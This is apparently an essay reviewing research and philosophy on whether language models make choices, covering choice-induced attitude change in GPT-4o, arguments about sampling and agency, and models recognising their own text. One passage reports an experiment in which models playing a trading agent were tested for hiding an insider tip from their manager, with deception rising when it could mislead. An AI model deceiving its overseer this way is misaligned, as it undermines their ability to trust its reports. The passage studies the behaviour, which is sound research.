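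Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the old experiments still have some value as evidence. If the artefact were the only cause, experiments with unequal first ratings should often have found a negative spread, but psychologists reported positive ones for decades, though negative results may have gone unpublished. Chen and Risen ran an experiment with a control group that gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice couldn't affect either rating. The spread was only slightly larger in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second, which is weak evidence that choosing changes preferences.

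Even a clear difference from such a control group could come from memory, because people may rate an object highly to match a choice they remember. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in both healthy people and patients with amnesia, ratings shifted only for objects they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting. Similarly, Gemma favours its first answer only when that answer is visible, since "xx" in its place gives Gemma nothing to be consistent with.

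A free-choice experiment on a language model would have the same flaw. A model might rate two films 5 each in one conversation, even though its ratings average 6 and 4 over many conversations. Its choice between them would then reflect those averages. Researchers can largely avoid this by averaging many first ratings of each film, which is hard to do with people because they remember their earlier answers. Researchers could also pick one of the films at random and prefill it as the model's choice. A random choice doesn't depend on which film the model rates higher, so any spread would have to come from having the choice in the conversation. A 2010 experiment that deceived people about what they had chosen still found a positive spread.

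### The essay GPT-4o was free to choose

The best-known claim that choosing changes a model's attitudes comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They asked GPT-4o to write a 600-word essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four seven-point scales. In control chats, GPT-4o wrote an essay on the normal distribution instead. Before the ratings, they told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions.

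In half of the 900 chats, the prompt stated that GPT-4o could freely choose which side to argue, but that the researchers already had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the rest, it ordered a particular essay. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
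| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that when GPT-4o had an apparent choice of essay, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after the favourable essay than after the critical one. This gap was about a third larger than when the model had no apparent choice. Repeats with the Chinese and Egyptian presidents gave similar results.

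Chen and Risen's artefact doesn't directly apply here. The researchers decided which essay they wanted in each chat, so they didn't sort chats by a choice that revealed an existing attitude. They also took no rating before the essay, and measured the effect by comparing groups. Selinger and Tapp note that the artefact doesn't affect essay experiments of this kind.

A milder version of the problem could still arise if GPT-4o sometimes refused to take the suggested side. If it refused to praise Putin mainly in chats where it would also have rated him low, discarding those chats would raise the average of the rest. Lehr and colleagues did discard and rerun refusals, and they had noticed that GPT-4o's ratings varied between accounts and from day to day. But refusals were rare, and the researchers ran all six conditions together on the same account and day, so selection is unlikely to explain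 much of the result.

A more serious weakness is that the two kinds of prompt differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The orders included "you must" and "I insist", while the other prompts politely explained a shortage and mentioned both sides. A polite request for a favourable essay, with the same explanation but no offer of a choice, would show whether the offer itself mattered. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when offered a choice, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for its ratings of quality and positivity hardly changed the result, though the essays might still have differed in other ways.

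About three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was ordered to write its essay. In similar experiments, people following orders typically change their attitudes little. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part of the gap may be an ordinary effect of context, in which a favourable essay makes favourable text more likely later in the conversation. They argue that context can't explain the extra shift when GPT-4o was given a choice, because having a choice should make no difference to a model. From this they infer that GPT-4o has an analogue of a human sense of self, but not that it is conscious.

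In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply that an offer of choice is also part of the context. Small changes in a prompt's wording often affect a model's answers, and nobody takes those effects as evidence of a self. They also repeated the first of Lehr and colleagues' two studies, in which every prompt offered a choice, and added a condition in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model had written the essay or the user had supplied it.

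This is good evidence that an essay can affect GPT-4o's ratings even if GPT-4o didn't write it. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and orders, so their data don't explain the extra shift. They also argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. That claim is too strong, since Gemma treated the same visible answer differently when the prompt attributed it to another model.

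In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they present new data that they believe refutes the criticism.

Researchers could test the disputed claim more directly by combining the two designs. They would keep the essay fixed and vary both the prompt before it and its apparent author. If the extra shift depends on GPT-4o treating the choice as its own, offering a choice should increase the effect when the essay appears as the model's reply, but not when the user supplies it. If the offer increases the effect equally in both cases, the wording of the prompt would be enough to explain the extra shift.

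## Whether a sampled answer can be a choice

Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model can choose anything. Part of the dispute is about sampling, because if a procedure outside the network draws the answer at random, it may seem wrong to say the model chose it.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of taking one option out of several. As Sunstein summarizes it in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when a preference among the options determines which one they take, and they pick when they are indifferent and take one without a reason.

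Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, illustrates picking with a bowl of sweets that all seem identical. Someone who may take only one, and would rather have one than none, has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular sweet. She quotes Leibniz, who wrote that there can be no choice between things that are absolutely indifferent, because a choice must have some reason. She adds that picking isn't always trivial, since the reasons for two important options can also be evenly balanced.

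"Pick a number from 1 to 10" has the same structure. The request is a reason to name a number in the range, but it doesn't favour 3 over 8. A person who answered 3 might be unable to say why, and nobody would conclude from this that they never act for reasons. A model's inability to explain its pick is therefore weak evidence that it isn't an agent.

A likelihood ratio shows how weak the lack of a reason for choosing a number is as evidence against agency. Suppose people have no reason for their particular number 90% of the time, and a system without agency never has a reason. Finding no reason is then only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely with the system as with a person. If only 5% of people who left Einstein off a list of great scientists had no reason for doing so, the ratio for that omission would be 20. Both percentages are invented, but requests for great scientists or a favourite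 animal are clearly better tests than requests for a number, because people usually have reasons for their answers to them. Even the choice of a number may be less arbitrary than it looks, since on Psotka and Kubovy's account people choose 7 because it seems spontaneous.

Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four ways to decide when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. DeepSeek-R1 was randomizing, in roughly this sense, when it followed Misaki and Akiba's instruction to write a random string and calculate its answer from it. A model that simply answers 7 is closer to picking.

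### The argument against choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can't be morally responsible for what they write. The argument has four premises:

1. Only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
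3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither of the two capacities in the second premise, so they lack this free will.

Keshet uses "commitment" to mean standing behind an action and being answerable for it. A random string that determines a model's answer is a commitment only in the weaker sense that it fixes the answer in advance.

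To support the first premise, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment, so only the deceiver can be blamed.

In the second premise, "intentionality" is a philosopher's term for being about something. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to that person, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's meaning intrinsic and the reading's meaning derived. Commitment requires intrinsic meaning, because people who make a promise must understand what they have promised and be able to recognise whether they have kept it.

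Keshet holds that people act freely when they weigh competing reasons and act on what they judge best, so the third premise doesn't require free actions to be uncaused or unpredictable.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet argues that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for understanding it, and that a model trained on text never encounters the things the words refer to. According to the studies Keshet cites, models that also process images or sound still rely mainly on text. Keshet also argues that a model has no point of view from which it could endorse or disown an answer. Sampling doesn't supply one, because randomness makes an answer unpredictable without making the model its author. Keshet extends this argument to models that reason in writing, which may generate several explanations and keep the most frequent one but don't recognise them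 as competing reasons.

Keshet answers four objections. The first is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that successful prediction doesn't show that these states mean anything to the system.

The second objection comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not its material. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough. This reply is incomplete, because functionalists also care about the causal roles of the states between inputs and outputs, and the experiments on planned rhymes suggest that models have some such states. A functionalist could also ask what intrinsic meaning adds once all the causal roles are present.

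Compatibilists, who hold that free will is possible even if every action has a cause, raise the third objection. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, require an action to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but denies that models meet it, arguing that statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But learned correlations might be how a model responds to reasons, much as the firing of neurons is how a person does.

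Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models already respond to reasons in a weak sense. Weak responsiveness, as Fischer and Ravizza define it, requires only that the same mechanism would produce a different action in at least one case where there was sufficient reason for it. GPT-4o seems to pass, since it stops answering 42 when asked to stop. A stricter standard would require an understandable pattern across many cases, and the evidence that models meet it is mixed. The models in Alonso's audit chose "sweet" less often after a sentence about a bakery case, which gave them no reason to avoid the word.

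The last objection is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

### Reasons before the draw

When a random draw breaks a tie, the reasons that narrowed the options still explain part of the result. Suppose a committee reduces 200 applicants to two equally good ones and then draws lots. Selecting one person from 200 takes 7.6 bits of information, of which the committee's reasons supply 6.6 and the lottery supplies 1. The reasons still explain why the committee rejected the other 198 applicants. In the same way, a request for an even number still explains why a sampled answer is even.

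Keshet could answer that the committee decided to draw lots and can defend that decision, whereas a developer or user sets a model's temperature. This difference counts against attributing the draw to the model, but it less clearly distinguishes models from people who pick. Someone who reaches for a sweet doesn't decide which brain process will direct their hand to that one.

A narrower distribution of answers doesn't by itself show that a model has reasons, so the comparison with the committee holds only if changing the reasons changes the distribution to match.

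The point about randomness also doesn't apply to a model that always gives its highest-scoring token. Keshet lists this method, greedy decoding, among the sampling strategies, although it involves no random draw. The rest of the fourth premise would still apply, so Keshet's case depends on the claims about meaning and ownership, not on sampling. Turning off the randomness doesn't create a choice either because, as Shkolnikov points out, taking the highest score only applies a fixed rule to scores the model has already produced. The dispute over whether the model chooses is therefore about how it produces the scores rather than how the decoder uses them.

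Keshet's conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which most choices don't require. A small child can choose strawberry ice cream, and a dog can choose one bowl of food over another, though neither is a suitable target for moral blame. Even if all four premises are true, a model might still choose in this weaker sense.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on randomness. A system has free will in a practical sense, even if its algorithms are deterministic, if there are good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. Neuroscience News reports that the philosopher Frank Martela applied ideas from Dennett and List to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and concluded that it meets all three conditions. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will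 to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's framework confuses functional autonomy with responsibility. If the two are separate, a system could make choices without being to blame for them.

### When the draw contradicts the model's ranking

Drawing at random from equally good answers does no harm, but it can when only one answer is right. In Shkolnikov's experiment with equipment logs, for example, sampling sometimes returned a false answer that the model had scored below the true one. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an answer as evidence of what the model preferred.

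The effect was fairly rare overall, even though Shkolnikov used questions that required counting because look-up questions would have left the sampler almost no chance of a wrong answer. Truncation still ruled out the false answer in most cases. If the one-in-five rate for the remaining cases holds for each model, ordinary sampling would produce a false answer in about 5% of all Gemma's cases and 1.3% of Qwen's. Some of these would be counting errors, in which the model itself scored the false answer higher.

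Shkolnikov then had an outside program choose the final answer instead of the model. The program picked "Yes" or "No" at random, without using the log or the model's scores, and returned the false answer about 53% of the time. Random selection would produce about 50% false answers whatever the model preferred. The model had favoured the truth in most of the cases tested, but someone who read only the transcripts would see a system that gave false reports about half the time, so a single false answer reveals little about the model.

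If sampling produces a false answer that the model ranked below the correct one, that answer is not a pick in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because the log gives a decisive reason to prefer the correct answer. It is more like a slip of the tongue. By contrast, a sampled 3 in place of the usual 7 doesn't override any reason, because the prompt contains no reason to prefer 7, even though the model may score it higher.

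The decoder has the most influence when the scores are close. With an underdetermined prompt, these are often cases where a person would also have to pick. When a model strongly favours one answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 favoured "Marcus", randomness can't be a reason to deny that it chose.

### Reasons as causes

Shkolnikov's account of agency draws on a 1963 essay by Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson argues that a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude and a belief. A man who flips a switch to turn on the light has a favourable attitude towards turning it on and believes that flipping the switch will do so. Such a reason rationalises the action, meaning that it shows what the person saw in it. Flipping the switch may also alert a burglar, but the man's reason doesn't rationalise the action when it is described as alerting a burglar.

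A person can have a reason for an action but perform it for a different reason. A driver might know that a detour would save fuel but take it only for the view. Both reasons make the detour sensible, but only the view explains why the driver took it. According to Davidson, a reason explains an action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and he argues that this "because" is causal.

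Davidson's account also fits picking. Any of countless actions would satisfy a desire to turn on the light, because the desire isn't for one exact movement at one exact moment. Similarly, wanting a sweet explains why someone took one, but not why they took that particular one. When people say they did something "for no reason", Davidson takes them to mean that they had no reason besides wanting to do it.

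A reason can also cause behaviour that the person doesn't choose. In *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, Speaks (2004) discusses Davidson's later example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his grip without choosing or meaning to.

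Suppose a user writes, "I've had enough black coffee, so don't choose bitter," and the model answers "sweet". The model may have followed the instruction, or the word "coffee" may have made "sweet" more likely by association. To test which, a researcher could keep most of the words but reverse the reason, for example with "I haven't had enough black coffee, so do choose bitter." A model that responds to the reason should change its answer, and the result should hold for other wordings.

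Shkolnikov ran an experiment of this kind with a fictional trading system called Alpha. Alpha receives inside information about a merger and buys shares, and its manager then asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. Some prompts gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns, which is a reason to hide the tip when hiding it would protect the profit. To test whether the objective also caused the models to hide the tip, Shkolnikov reversed the rule so that hiding it would forfeit the profit. If the models were pursuing the objective, including it in the prompt should then have made them less likely to hide the tip.

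For positively worded questions, adding the objective made both models more likely to favour hiding the tip, even when this forfeited the profit. The increase for Gemma was 12 percentage points when hiding the tip protected the profit and 3 points when it forfeited the profit. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The smaller increases in the second case could mean that the profit had some influence. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the models often failed separate questions about how hiding the tip would affect the profit. They may have misunderstood the rule instead of ignoring the objective.

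Changing whether the manager already knew about the tip had a clearer effect. With the profit unaffected either way, Gemma was 33 points more likely to favour hiding the tip if the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen was 13 points more likely. So the models responded to whether a false answer could mislead anyone. The size of the response depended heavily on wording, though. Gemma's effect was 59 points for positively worded questions and 8 points for negatively worded ones.

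Shkolnikov still doesn't conclude that the models have agency, which requires an objective that belongs to the system itself. Training and the prompt can supply every objective seen in these experiments, so the behaviour gives no evidence of a further one. This adds a condition to Davidson's account, which requires a reason to cause the action but places no condition on the reason's origin. People also get many of their aims from their genes, parents and culture. Shkolnikov is willing to attribute agency to a Venus flytrap, whose persistent internal state isn't fully set by its surroundings, but evolution gave the flytrap its objectives much as training gives a model its objectives. Shkolnikov needs to explain why getting objectives from training rules out agency when getting them from evolution doesn't.

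### Outputs as actions

G. and Lindsey suggest that training as an assistant changes how a model relates to its own text. A base model predicts text written by other people, and its predictions don't affect what it reads next, so recognising its own output would not help it. On a widely discussed view, such a model is a simulator that can continue any character's words without identifying with that character. Later training usually applies only to the assistant's replies, and often rewards useful replies instead of likely ones. G. and Lindsey propose that the model then moves from simulating the assistant to what they call enaction, in which it treats its outputs as actions that will shape its future inputs.

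From this they predict that an enacting model should recognise text it has produced, keep its predictions more certain while replying to limit the noise that sampling adds, and form firmer plans when several replies would be reasonable. The low entropy they measured on models' own replies and the narrow range of topics fit these predictions. On this view, a strong default answer to an underdetermined prompt helps an agent keep its behaviour coherent, though other researchers have described the same narrowing as an unwanted loss of variety.

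When G. and Lindsey told five models to write as a pirate or a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The recognition therefore isn't limited to the assistant character. The assistant does seem to have a special status, though, because in a separate test Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

The training results are harder to reconcile with the theory that models learn to treat outputs as actions by experiencing their consequences. If that were so, the effect should depend on training with the model's own replies, but it had already appeared after OLMo-3 was trained on fixed example replies. G. and Lindsey find this surprising. They suggest that training makes the model's predictions more certain in the assistant's turn, which makes its own text less surprising to it and its next predictions even more certain. That could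 explain the lower entropy without any change in how the model treats its outputs.

Their findings count against Keshet's claim that a model's computations involve no self-reference, since models process their own text differently from other models' text. Gemma 3 12B also stuck to a visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. But Keshet requires being answerable for a text, which is much more than recognising it as one's own.

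### What evidence each side would accept

Keshet's position is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher showed a model its conflicting arguments about promises, and the model reconciled them and kept to the result in later conversations. That would undermine Keshet's example. But Keshet already regards convincing moral reasoning as simulation, and would probably say the same of this unless the argument meant something to the model itself, which on Keshet's view behaviour alone can't establish. Contact with the physical world might count for more, because the lack of it is one of Keshet's reasons for denying that words have meaning for a model.

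List judges whether a system is an agent by which explanation of its behavior works best. In Alonso's audit, a rule such as "choose the first word" predicts most of LFM2-24B-A2B's answers, so treating the model as an agent with preferences adds little there. The case for agency would be stronger for a model that kept finding new ways to reach a goal as circumstances changed. Whether a sampled answer can be a choice could therefore depend on the model and the task.

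Shkolnikov would want causal evidence that an objective organises a model's behaviour and doesn't come from the prompt, the training or the software around the model. If a model stops pursuing a task once the software no longer prompts it to continue, the persistence came from the software. If it carries on, that is weak evidence of an objective, because a model without one also keeps generating text until it produces a stop token. It is hard to see how a model's objective could be independent of its training, since training sets all its weights. Shkolnikov suggests that learning through physical interaction might help, but doesn't claim it would be enough.

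G. and Lindsey's hypothesis is easier to test. They don't know whether models recognise their own text by its style, by the character it expresses or by comparing it with a stored intention, and only the last would directly link recognition to a plan. In a further test, a researcher could ask a model for a number from 1 to 10 and tell it either that it will have to write that many paragraphs or that a different model will. The researcher would then compare the probabilities of the ten numbers before sampling, in both the base and the tuned model. If tuned models treat their outputs as actions, changing who has to write the paragraphs should affect their probabilities more than those of base models. Shkolnikov could still ask where any preference for less work came from.
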